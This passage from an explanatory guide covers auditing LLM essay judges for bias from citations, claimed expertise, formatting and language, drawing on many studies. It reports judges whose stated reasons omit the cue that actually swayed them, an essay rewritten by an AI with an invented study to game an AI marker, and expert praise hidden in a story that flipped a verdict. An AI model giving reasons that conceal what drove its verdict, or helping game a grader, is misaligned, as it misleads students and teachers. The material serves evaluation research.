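Real essays differ in several ways at once. Essays with citations may also be longer, better organised and written by stronger students, and different judges may have marked different essays. Regression estimates how much each feature contributes to the score while holding the others constant.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a general method for this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Their models are generalised linear models, which extend ordinary regression to outcomes such as a mark from 1 to 6 or a choice between two texts. A version for the essay audit could give each judgement a hidden score φ:

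$$\phi = \theta_{\text{essay}} + \alpha_{\text{judge}} + \beta_{1}\,\text{citation} + \beta_{2}\,\text{formatting} + \beta_{3}\,\text{length}$$

The term θ stands for the quality of the original essay and α for the judge's leniency, the opposite of severity. The βs are the effects of the edits. Cutpoints c₁, c₂ and so on divide the hidden scale into marks:

$$P(\text{mark} \le j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c_j - \phi)}}$$

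If φ is 0.5 below the cutpoint between a 3 and a 4, Callum has a 38% chance of at least a 4. A citation effect of β₁ = 0.8 raises it to 57%. If φ is 3 above the same cutpoint, the effect raises the chance only from 95% to 98%. The cutpoints need not be equally spaced, so the step from a 3 to a 4 can differ in size from the step from a 5 to a 6.

If teachers also mark the essays, the model can include separate citation effects for teachers and LLM judges. The difference between these effects is often the most useful number in the audit. If a fitting reference raises φ by 0.3 for trained teachers and 0.9 for the judge, the judge gives the reference much more credit than the teachers who use the rubric do. Another term can let the citation effect differ between strong and weak essays.

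Dubois and colleagues fit their models with Bayesian methods, which combine a rough prior belief about each effect with the data to produce a range of plausible values and a probability for each. These methods also allow partial pooling. When one teacher has marked only ten essays, the model moves that teacher's estimated severity towards the average for teachers instead of relying on those ten marks alone. An evaluator can also define a range of effects too small to matter, and treat an effect as negligible if its whole plausible range lies inside it. Dubois and colleagues mention −0.18 to 0.18 on the scale of φ as a common choice.

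Their approach can also show why markers disagree. In one example with simulated data, human and LLM graders appeared to agree less often than they would by chance. Agreement rose substantially after the researchers removed each grader's estimated leniency and simulated the marks again, so consistent differences in leniency had caused most of the disagreement. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also emphasises such what-if simulations, which need no new judgements. Both works demonstrate the method on simulated examples, so they show what it can estimate but don't measure how biased any real judge is.

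For pairwise comparisons, the regression is the d + b model with extra terms. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, applied one to MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with verdicts from GPT-4. They combined it with a many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that separates ability from task difficulty and marker severity. They estimated an order effect of −0.165, which means that the judge would pick the first of two equal answers 46% of the time. The printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero, but its asymmetry around the estimate suggests that the upper bound is missing a minus sign. Longer answers had an advantage of 0.163 per standard deviation of length, and answers from the judge's own model family had one of 0.411.

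*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that leaving out the order term also makes a judge look worse at telling good texts from bad ones, even if every pair appears in both orders and the evaluator averages the results. The paper defines D as the rate at which a judge picks the first of two equal texts minus the rate at which it picks the second, which equals tanh(b/2). For texts of similar quality, the judge's apparent sensitivity to quality shrinks by a factor of about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equal texts 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so it appears only about 36% as sensitive as it is. A school comparing judges might reject this one for judging quality poorly when its main fault is an order effect.

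The correction can also change which model ranks first. Katoch and colleagues note that in MT-Bench, the model claude-v1 was shown second far more often than first. Claude-v1 topped the ranking when Liu and colleagues left out the order term, but GPT-4 came first when they included it, as it did in human votes.

Regression can't separate the effects of features that always occur together. If every essay with a reference also has headings, the data can't show which of them raised the mark. Adjusting for length also doesn't make a cited essay comparable with an uncited one if the student who found the source also reasoned better. Matched versions are worth the extra work because every version of an essay has the same underlying quality, θ, so differences in quality can't be mistaken for a citation effect.

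### Why not just read the judge's reasons?

Reading fifty of a judge's explanations is much easier than running 4,800 judgements, and it sometimes reveals a bias. Ye and colleagues call a bias explicit when it is stated openly in the judge's explanation, as when a judge favoured answers because they had citations. In their example of an implicit bias, a judge gave an answer a higher score when told it was a revised version, but its justifications stayed much the same and never mentioned the revision. These case studies show that both kinds occur, but not how often.

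Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, measured how often judges mention a cue that sways them. Six LLM judges compared pairs of texts and gave a short reason for each choice. The researchers used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing test. After each text they added a made-up label, such as one attributing it to an expert in the field or dating it to 1950. They then swapped the labels without moving the texts.

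They measured how much the swap changed the share of pairs in which the judge chose the first text, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label. Averaged over all judges and kinds of label, the swap changed this share by about 18 percentage points for the factual answers and 23 for the stories. The explanations mentioned the label in about 10% of cases for the factual answers and 2% for the stories.

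The result closest to authority bias comes from GPT-4o on the factual answers. Swapping the "expert" and "unknown source" labels moved its choices by 18 points, and none of the explanations mentioned the label. The experiment is small, and the researchers don't report how much the verdicts varied when nothing was changed. But swapping "male" and "female" labels never moved any judge by more than 6 points, so the 18-point shift is unlikely to be noise.

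A judge's explanations can also suggest a bias that has little effect on its choices. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of the factual answers, yet swapping the ethnicity labels moved its choices by only 3 points. Someone who audited this judge by reading its explanations would have worried about ethnicity and would probably have missed the effect of the "educated" and "uneducated" labels on the stories. Those labels moved its choices by 74 points and appeared in 13% of its explanations.

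Tapwal and colleagues tested whether judges' explanations change with the label. Five small open models compared summaries of the same document. In most experiments, these were two paraphrases with the same content. The models saw the summaries with no labels, with true labels saying whether an LLM or an older program had written each one, with those labels reversed, and with an impressive but meaningless badge. In a fifth condition, they first saw the reversed labels and then learned the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts after this correction in 76% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, although the summaries had not changed.

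Even when a label did not change the verdict, the explanation changed a great deal. Tapwal and colleagues measured this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and reported an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those values look too high, because under the study's formula they imply that the embeddings of two explanations of the same verdict point in largely opposite directions. The study also has no confidence intervals. The changed verdicts are stronger evidence than the exact distance, but they come from comparisons of near-identical summaries, where a small influence can change the verdict.

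A model's explanation can be accurate and relevant even when its verdict depends on the order of the options. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original machine-learning research proposal and a copy with a planted flaw. Many picked the original in one order but not in the other. In the order where they chose correctly, their reasons usually identified the flaw (92.0% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to another LLM that checked them). A teacher who saw only that explanation could not tell that the verdict depended on the order.

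A judge's explanation covers only one verdict on one prompt, but measuring bias requires knowing how the verdict would change if the prompt were slightly different. If the judge writes that Callum "supports his view with research", that is a good reason to delete the Harvard study citation and run the judge again. The same test applies if the judge praises only his clear position, because the citation may still have raised his mark.

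## How far do citations and claimed expertise sway a judge?

Callum's phrase "as a Harvard study proved" combines a citation with an appeal to prestige. Most researchers have tested one or the other, usually on chatbot answers, maths solutions or computer code. Few experiments have used student writing, and those were small.

### Invented citations in chatbot answers

Ye and colleagues published an early measurement in October 2024 with their CALM framework. They took 150 pairs of answers to varied chatbot requests and added an invented source to one answer in each pair. The table compares how often six judges kept their verdict when nothing changed (the consistency rate) and when the fake source was added (the robustness rate).

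| Judge | Same verdict on a repeat | Same verdict after a fake citation | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

ChatGPT changed about 9 of every 100 verdicts when it simply judged the same pairs again, and about 34 after the fake citation, so noise explains only a small part of the change. For GPT-4o, the figures were about 8 and 21. Because there were so few pairs, the difference between the two rates has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points for each model. The effect is clear for ChatGPT, GPT-4o and Qwen2, probable for GLM-4, and too small to distinguish from noise for the other two.

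If all the pairs were alike, these gaps would mean that ChatGPT picked its usual favourite 95% of the time before the edit and 68% after it, compared with 96% and 81% for GPT-4o and 92% and 91% for GPT-4-Turbo. Real pairs differ, however. In Ye and colleagues' example, the citation is added to the weaker answer, so a changed verdict means that the judge moved towards the citation. If some citations were added to answers that the judge already preferred, the true influence could be larger than these figures suggest.

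Fake web addresses changed fewer verdicts than fake book references or quotations did, and this held for every judge. Ye and colleagues suggest that web addresses interfere less because they are short and familiar. A quotation also adds words that seem to support the answer, so part of its effect may come from its content rather than its source. All six judges date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may react differently.

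Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested newer models such as GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but measured hallucinations (plausible but false statements) rather than marks. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts that attach a source to a claim about general knowledge, science, law or medicine. The prompts cover all four combinations of true or false claims and real or invented sources. Seven models responded to the prompts, and another LLM labelled each response as a hallucination or not.

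Adding a source increased hallucinations in all seven models, averaged over true and false claims. The worst results came from true claims with invented sources, where the hallucination rate rose by 3 to 22 percentage points across the models, and from 18% to 37% for GPT 5.4 mini. Genuine sources also made six of the seven models less accurate about true claims. With false claims, invented sources made three models less accurate and three more accurate. Deference to citations alone doesn't explain these results, because it should do damage mainly when a source backs a false claim.

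Khurana and colleagues conclude that citations can lead models to deny correct facts, although the yes-or-no label doesn't record which part of a response was false. If essay judges react the same way, a student could lose marks for a fake reference. For example, a judge might mark Callum's correct statement that teenagers need sleep as false because the study cited for it looks suspicious. AuthorityBench shows that citations interfere with how models handle facts, but it isn't evidence that they inflate marks.

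Two of its smaller findings are worth testing on essays. Citing an invented paper in an obscure journal had about as much effect as citing an invented one in *Nature*. The wording of the citation mattered more than the journal's prestige. Opening a sentence with "According to" and the source was among the most disruptive formats in five of the seven models, and giving only an author and year was the least disruptive in six.

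### Does an expert's approval change the score?

Claimed expertise is easier to isolate than a citation, because a researcher can add one sentence to a finished answer without giving the judge new evidence about the subject. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did this with maths solutions that contained deliberate errors. Judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added sentence, such as a claim that a mathematics expert had validated it.

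Detailed results are available for four judges on six collections of maths problems, or 24 combinations. The expert sentence raised the average score in 18 of them, and the average increase among those 18 was 2.5%. At that rate, a solution with a score of 3.6 would gain about 0.09 points. The average effect across all 24 combinations is smaller, because the score stayed the same or fell in the other six. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most consistent, with increases of 3.3% to 6.2% on all six collections.

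Not every extra sentence would probably have had the same effect, since a plea for sympathy raised the score in only 7 of the 24 combinations. However, claiming that the judge had approved similar reasoning before worked better than mentioning an expert. Mentioning an expert was also a minor problem compared with the judges' usual leniency. Without any persuasive sentence, three of the four judges gave these faulty solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4, though some of that may be fair credit for sound steps.

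Expert labels had little effect on judges of computer code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used correct and incorrect human-written programs from beginners' programming contests. The researchers added a comment at the top of each program and asked the judge whether the program did its task. A comment saying an expert wrote the program changed the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted by between −0.1 and +4.1 percentage points, depending on the programming language. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the changes went in both directions.

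A comment saying that a beginner had written the program had a larger and more consistent effect. It lowered the share of correct programs that GPT-4o accepted by 4 to 6 percentage points, and the share that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted by 9 to 19 points. The judges also rejected more of the incorrect programs, so the comment seems to have made them more likely to reject programs in general. A comment that simply called the code correct had an even larger effect, raising the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49% to 83% and the share of incorrect ones from about 17% to 42%.

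In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) similarly found that weak CVs lowered scores more reliably than impressive CVs raised them. Four models scored 500 abstracts from five sciences on ten criteria, such as clarity and originality, then scored each abstract again with an invented CV for its first author, either impressive or weak. The impressive CVs hardly changed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, but it was among the models most affected by the weak ones. In a third experiment, the names of famous scientists also raised some scores.

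The design makes the size of these effects uncertain. Many abstracts started with top marks that could not rise, so Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. Extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle after almost any change to the prompt, so some of the rise at the bottom and the fall at the top might have occurred with any CV. Testing a neutral CV of the same length would have shown how much.

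Still, the results for code and abstracts suggest that signs of low status can matter more than signs of high status. When swapping "expert" and "unknown source" labels moved GPT-4o's choices by 18 points in the experiment described earlier, the "expert" label may have helped, the "unknown source" label may have hurt, or both. In a school, mentioning in the prompt that a student is in a lower set or new to the subject could be a bigger risk than a student's boasting.

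Expert labels can also matter when several LLM judges discuss a verdict. In *Belief in Authority*, a model playing a member of the general public discussed pairs of texts with a model in a role such as judge, mentor or expert. On one set of texts, GPT-4o in the public role agreed with the expert's first verdict 70% of the time at the start and 76% after four turns. The model in the expert role kept its position while the other sometimes changed its own, which explains the shift better than deference to the role does. When the model in the authoritative role was neutral, the other did not follow it. The study measures agreement between the models' verdicts, not their accuracy, so the expert's influence may have improved some of them.

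### What happens with student writing?

No More Marking tested whether expert endorsements would sway a model judging children's writing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first made 398 comparisons between stories by ten-year-olds, all of which teachers had already judged. The company then added statements from two supposed experts to the prompt, always favouring the story that the teachers considered weaker. The model changed 75% of its decisions and then agreed with the teachers in only 15% of comparisons.

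If all the changes were in the experts' favour, as the company's account implies, the model must have agreed with the teachers about 90% of the time before it saw the experts' view. It therefore abandoned roughly five of every six decisions that matched the teachers'. This is by far the largest effect of claimed expertise in any of these studies, but the test was also the most direct. The experts told the judge which story was better, rather than just vouching for a fact or an author. Their view also appeared in the prompt, where a model might reasonably treat it as guidance from the person running the assessment. No More Marking accepts that one could defend the model for taking account of new evidence.

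The company also tried a version that a student could use. In one pair of stories, it added expert praise to the end of the lower-rated story and expert criticism to the end of the higher-rated one. The model had consistently preferred the higher-rated story, but now consistently chose the other. Its explanation discussed spelling, grammar and organisation and did not mention the experts. One pair shows that this reversal can happen, but not how often. Hiding instructions to the judge in an essay is a separate security problem.

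A small newsletter experiment, Wondering About AI's *I ran over 1,000 API calls*, is closer to Callum's Harvard study. A parent had four OpenAI models mark a mediocre essay out of 10, with separate marks for organisation, evidence and conventions such as punctuation. Claude then rewrote the essay to impress an AI marker. It added an invented 2024 Stanford study by a named researcher, words such as "notwithstanding" and "ergo", phrases copied from the rubric, and announcements of what the essay would prove. Each model marked each version 20 times.

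Three of the four models gave the rewritten essay full marks. The fourth, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2, raised the essay's mark by more than 1.5 points. A stricter rubric widened the gap between the honest and rewritten essays from 1.60 to 3.85 points, because it lowered the honest essay's mark from 8.40 to 6.15 but did not lower the rewritten essay's.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the Stanford study, because the study never appeared without the ornate words, rubric phrases and announcements. The conventions scores suggest that something else contributed. The original essay contained comma splices, for which the reasoning model gave it 1 out of 2 for conventions every time under the strict rubric. A total of 10 requires 2 out of 2 for conventions, and a citation can't earn that point. Either the rewrite fixed the comma splices, or the essay's general polish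 led the judges to overlook them.

Removing the citation from the rewritten essay might also fail to show whether the citation affected the mark. Suppose the invented study, the ornate words and the rubric phrases would each add one point to an essay marked 8.4. Together they would take it to 11.4, but the scale stops at 10. Without the study the total would still be 10.4, so the essay would keep full marks and the study would seem to have no effect, as would either of the other two features if removed alone. A better test would start with essays in the middle of the scale and use every combination of features, including the citation by itself. With four features, that takes 16 versions of each essay.

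The same difficulty affects some larger experiments. When Yin and colleagues tested authority bias, the LLM that added fake citations to the wrong answers also added scholarly jargon such as "empirically validated", and it rewrote the correct answers in a casual or hesitant style. Their test therefore measures the combined effect of citations and academic style. Judges may see that combination in practice, but a teacher can't learn from the test how much a citation alone sways a judge.

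Searches turned up no published experiment that varies only the citations in student essays. In one of the closest studies, Walsh and Ivan made edits such as padding and misspelling, but none involved citations. Another, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026), compared the marks that three recent models and university staff gave to 761 psychology assignments. It related the marks to 33 features, such as vocabulary, sentence structure and length, but not to the number or quality of references.

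Nobody can yet say how many marks Callum would gain from his Harvard study. The tests on chatbot answers make some gain plausible, but the tests on code and maths suggest it could be small. The newsletter experiment shows that a larger combination of tricks can work on models as recent as GPT-5.2.

### Why might a citation raise a mark?

Language models learn from text in which references often accompany careful work. Khurana and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the same shortcut people use, treating a citation as a sign of reliability. This shortcut can be right on average. Suppose half the essays in a class are strong, and 60% of the strong essays but only 30% of the weak ones cite a source. If a marker knew nothing else about an essay, a citation would raise the chance that it was strong from 50% to 67%.

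But a judge that has read the essay can assess the reasoning directly, so the citation should add much less. If students learn that citations raise marks, weak writers will probably come to cite sources as often as strong ones, and a citation would then add nothing. The shortcut explains why expert labels can change scores for maths and code, where only correctness should count. It doesn't easily explain why AuthorityBench's models became less accurate about true claims when a source appeared.

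Another explanation is that the judge can't check sources. Khurana and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM that labelled their responses couldn't. Checking is laborious for teachers too. The University of Sydney's *When a real reference isn't real evidence* describes markers who search a source for the claimed idea and sometimes read whole sections by hand, for example when the source is a scanned image of an old text. It also warns that AI tools can produce references that look plausible and are correctly formatted.

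In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses when the prompt didn't ask for any. The invented references appeared when the prompt requested sources. A student who asks a chatbot to add references to a finished essay could therefore hand in fake ones without knowing it, and the judge would have no way to tell.

However, a judge that can check the work can still defer to a supposed expert over evidence it gathered itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that could inspect the result of a database transfer. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but after reading a supposed expert's false assessment, it failed the work with a score of 0.70. Without that assessment, the same judge gave 0.99. This is a single illustrated case, and it concerns software.

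A judge can also appear biased because it is following its rubric. The AI grading prompt in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) instructs the model to consider how specific and well integrated the references are. The invented Stanford study, with its year and named researcher, is specific, and a fluent writer can integrate it well. A judge that gives it credit is following the instruction, even though the reference is worthless as evidence. The prompt also lets the model use its own knowledge to verify facts, but that helps only when that knowledge covers the relevant literature.

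*Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) offers a more careful prompt for judging stories that eleven- and twelve-year-olds write from a source text. The prompt instructs the judge to credit students for building details from the source into their own narrative, and to check whether copying could explain apparently good writing. A longer story earns more only if the added text supplies more of the evidence that the rubric describes. This judge can distinguish good use of the source from mere mention because it can see the source, whereas Callum's judge has only his word for what Harvard proved.

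These explanations predict different results, so Callum's essay could help to separate them. Suppose that in the earlier case, where he cites a book about sleep in old age, the book's title makes the mismatch plain. If his mark still rises, the judge's inability to look things up can't be the reason. If the rise disappears when the rubric no longer requires supported reasons, the rubric was probably responsible. If the book raises his mark even under a rubric that covers only spelling and punctuation, the most likely cause is a learned association between references and good writing.

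## How far do formatting and polished language sway a judge?

Callum could keep his argument but set it out under headings, or ask a chatbot to make his sentences sound more grown-up. Adding headings tests for beauty bias in the narrow sense, but a higher mark for the rewritten sentences may be justified, because many rubrics reward good language. Tests of layout have used chatbot answers and maths solutions, while some studies of language have used real student essays.

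### The same answer with and without formatting

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) contains the cleanest test of layout. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two versions of an answer to each of 50 questions, with the same content. One was in plain prose and the other in Markdown, a simple code in which asterisks and hash signs mark bold text, lists and headings. Five judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. The table shows the formatted version's lead, which is its share of the verdicts minus the plain version's, in percentage points.

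| Judge | All topics | Maths | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76 | +100 | +25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72 | +95 | +40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68 | +100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40 | +25 | +10 |
| GPT-4o | +10 | +35 | −45 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred formatting overall, and all five favoured it less in creative writing than in maths. Each topic had only ten questions, so small differences mean little. The topics did not include argumentative essays. If judges treat those more like creative writing than like maths, headings would help Callum less than the overall figures suggest.

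Formatting can also make an answer easier to read, in which case preferring it would be reasonable. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose which version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs. They picked the formatted version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on barely half the pairs. On the same pairs, GPT-4o picked the formatted version 53% of the time, and the other judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people are a very small sample, and one of them designed the experiment. But even if the true human figure were 70%, the top of its margin of error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97% would still be 27 points higher.

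These figures measure how often formatting decides between two otherwise equal texts, not how much it adds to a score. A judge that gives headings only a hundredth of a mark could still choose the text with headings every time. A test of whether formatting can outweigh quality has to add the formatting to the worse text only.

Formatting rarely led judges to choose a wrong answer in a maths test by Yin and colleagues, which used 500 pairs of formatted wrong solutions and plain correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 95.2%, and Google's smaller Gemma 4 26B 91.2%. The researchers did not test the same pairs without the formatting, so some of the errors may be ordinary maths mistakes.

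Zhou and colleagues found larger effects with chatbot answers, where quality is less clear-cut. They started with pairs in which people had preferred one answer. An LLM then added attractive formatting to the worse answer and removed it from the better one, leaving 304 usable pairs. After the edit, 12% of previously correct verdicts became wrong for the Chinese model Kimi K2, 14% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 41% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. All seven general-purpose judges in the study lost more correct verdicts to formatting than to fake citations, for which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure was 3%.

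Some of those changes are probably noise. The measure counts only verdicts that start out right, so any random change makes them worse. Across all twelve biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 Turbo's counts were 1,087 and 118, a gap that is much harder to explain by chance. The researchers may also have made the effect look smaller by dropping any pair for which Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human preference after the edit. That model favored formatting most in Soumik's test, so the dropped pairs may include the ones where formatting mattered most.

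None of these three experiments used student work, and searches found no published test that changes only the layout of a student's essay. They also don't separate bold text, tables or emoji from other kinds of formatting, so they can't show whether Callum's bold "very important" would help him. The bold may never reach the judge, because a language model can detect it only if the school's software passes on the code for it, and software that extracts plain text will remove it.

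When the judge sees an essay's formatting, the formatting is probably a bigger risk in comparative judgement than in ordinary marking. An advantage worth a hundredth of a mark usually disappears when a judge gives a whole number from 1 to 6, but it can decide a comparison between two nearly equal essays.

### Penalties for informal and non-native English

The most direct evidence on language comes from Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, Python programming and essays on social topics. They then made three altered copies of each answer. One had errors in grammar, spelling and punctuation, one used slang and a chatty tone, and one imitated the phrasing of a non-native speaker, such as "2x is becoming 8" in a maths answer.

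Two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked every version from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only whether the content was correct. It explicitly forbade penalties for grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language and non-standard English. The essays lost marks anyway:

| Change to the essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 70B | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
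| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A loss of 1.90 points is about a fifth of the range. On the 1-to-6 scale used for Ines's essay, a fifth of the range would be about one mark, enough to lower her score to Callum's 3.

The study also reports a standardised effect of 4.25 for Llama and informal language, which sounds enormous. This statistic, Cohen's d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes:

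$$d = \frac{1.90}{0.45} \approx 4.25$$

The effect size of 4.25 is so large because the standard deviation of the losses, which is its denominator, is tiny. The marks were whole numbers, so this average and spread are possible only if at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. The penalty was therefore very consistent, at about two points. If marks in an ordinary class had a standard deviation of 1.5, the average loss of 1.90 would be about 1.3 standard deviations, which is large but far below 4.25.

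The regularity may come from the study's design. Jadhav and colleagues wrote all the answers, gave every original a mark between 7 and 10, and applied the same kinds of edit throughout. Real students differ much more. The study also has no neutral rewrite, which would show whether marks fall after any rewording, and no independent teachers marked the altered essays. A chatty version can lose a qualification or make a reason vaguer, in which case part of the penalty would be fair. Even narrow edits can change more than intended. In an example from *Inside the Scorer*, an LLM asked to damage only spelling and punctuation also removed the capital letters at the start of sentences.

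Some results could also be due to chance, because there were 18 combinations of model, subject and edit. Seven results were statistically significant, and five of them, all for essays, would remain so under the Holm correction. The other two are Qwen's penalty for grammar errors in essays and its penalty for non-native phrasing in maths, which was the only significant result outside the essays. The penalties for informal and non-native English in essays are reliable for the two models and 20 questions tested.

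Jadhav and colleagues argue that maths and programming marks were mostly unaffected because a model can recognise a correct solution however the student words it, whereas an essay calls for an overall judgement, which style can influence. A ceiling effect may also have hidden the bias in maths, because both models gave most maths answers nearly full marks whatever the wording.

Other work shows that a language model can be much less sensitive to style. Walsh and Ivan had an LLM rewrite 545 real student answers at different reading levels, measured by word and sentence length. The original answers read at about a US tenth-grade level and scored an average of 3.11 out of 5. Simplifying them to a third-grade level lowered the average to 2.89, and making them more complex raised it to 3.22. One simplified answer, with sentences as short as "Both are right", kept its original score of 4.6.

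The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because longer words are not the opposite of slang. The scoring systems also differ. Jadhav and colleagues asked a model for a mark and told it to ignore style. Walsh and Ivan's system uses newer models to identify features of the content, such as a suggestion for resolving a conflict, and a regression trained on human marks turns those features into a score. Style therefore has fewer ways to influence the result in their system. Walsh and Ivan both work for the company that runs the test, but their figures are plausible, and they do report a small advantage for complex wording.

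### Real essays at three universities

Only real coursework and exams can show how much language matters outside such experiments. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a study of 761 psychology essays that 125 students at three British universities had written for their degrees. A team led from Cambridge collected the essays and had three recent models mark them: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. There are five degree classes, from a fail to a first, and the models' marks fell in the same class as the official ones for 63% of the essays from Cambridge, 53% from Nottingham and 35% from Manchester Metropolitan.

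The models' marks also bunched in the middle of the scale. On average, every model gave essays with an official mark of 75, a solid first, several points less, and essays with a 50 several points more. Agreement was best in the high 50s and low 60s. A model that marks near the middle will often be right when most essays belong there. This helps to explain the gap between the universities, because official marks varied least at Cambridge and most at Manchester Metropolitan.

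In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, part of the same team (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues) tried 27 prompts with each model on 153 of the essays. They compared the results with simply giving every essay its university's average mark, which takes no skill in judging essays. At one university, the average mark had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 7.0 points, while the best combination of model and prompt had an error of 5.8 and the worst 10.9. At another, where marks varied more, the average mark's error was 11.4, compared with 9.7 for the best combination and 13.9 for the worst. The models did pick up something about quality, but even the best combinations beat the average mark by less than two points. That margin probably overstates their advantage, because the researchers chose the best combinations on the same essays they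 used to measure the error.

Corsi and colleagues report that all three models were more sensitive than human examiners to an essay's length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity. They calculated correlations between marks and features of the text in 608 essays that had not been used to choose the prompts. The finding fits the idea that models overrate polished language, but correlations are weaker evidence than a controlled edit would be.

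One reason is that students who understand a subject well tend to have more to say and more technical words to say it with. Human marks rise with vocabulary for the same reason, so the comparison with examiners removes some of this problem. It introduces another, because random variation in marks weakens their correlation with everything else:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

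Here reliability is the share of the variation in marks that would reappear if the same kind of marker judged the essays again. Suppose examiners' marks and a model's marks follow vocabulary equally closely, with a true correlation of 0.5. If the examiners' reliability is 0.6 and the model's is 0.95, the observed correlations will be 0.39 and 0.49. The model's marks will appear to follow vocabulary more closely even though they don't. The Cambridge-led team found that the models gave the same or similar marks when they judged an essay again, so reliability could account for part of the difference.

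One study made controlled edits to essays and the other used real students, but neither did both. A new study could combine them by changing the vocabulary of some real students' essays and having both models and examiners mark them again.

### Why do other researchers find short essays overrated?

Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, report what looks like the opposite of the Cambridge result. They had six GPT and Llama models mark more than 5,000 essays, some by American pupils aged roughly 12 to 16 and others by university students learning English. The models gave higher marks than human markers to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower marks to longer essays with small language errors. Agreement between the models and human markers was poor throughout. On the pupils' essays, two human markers had a quadratically weighted kappa of 0.72 with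 each other, and no model got above 0.30 with either of them.

The conflict over length may be smaller than it looks, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the differences between marks. Suppose examiners' marks have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.3 with length, while a model's have a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of 0.5. For an essay one standard deviation longer than average, the examiners give 0.3 × 10 = 3 extra points and the model gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. An essay two standard deviations shorter than average loses 6 points with the examiners but only 4 with the model. A model that bunches its marks in the middle can therefore follow length more closely than examiners do and still appear to overrate short essays.

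Bunching could also explain some of the apparent harshness about small errors. Grammar software found at least one error in every essay that had earned the highest possible human mark. A judge that avoids top marks will underrate those essays, and anyone who looks for a reason will find an error in each. Mathew and colleagues inspected the largest disagreements by hand and noticed that the models' feedback often complained about such errors, which makes a real penalty more likely. But a model's explanation doesn't reliably show what affected its mark. The edits by Jadhav and colleagues are better evidence that errors themselves lower marks, though only by 0.3 to 0.6 points out of 10.

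Differences between the essays probably matter too. The pupils' essays with high human marks were much longer than those with low marks, and many of the weakest made claims with hardly any support. Length is a fair sign there of how far a pupil has developed an argument, but it is a weaker sign in university assignments, which often have a word limit.

In studies of language, models generally took marks off for errors and slang, and gave higher marks to essays with richer vocabulary. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares models with teachers more directly. In that study, 37 German teachers and five models rated 20 stories by pupils in years 7 and 8, scoring aspects of content and language separately and then each story as a whole. OpenAI's o1 agreed closely with the teachers about spelling and punctuation, with a correlation of 0.81, but the correlation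 was only 0.47 for the main part of the story and 0.13 for the introduction.

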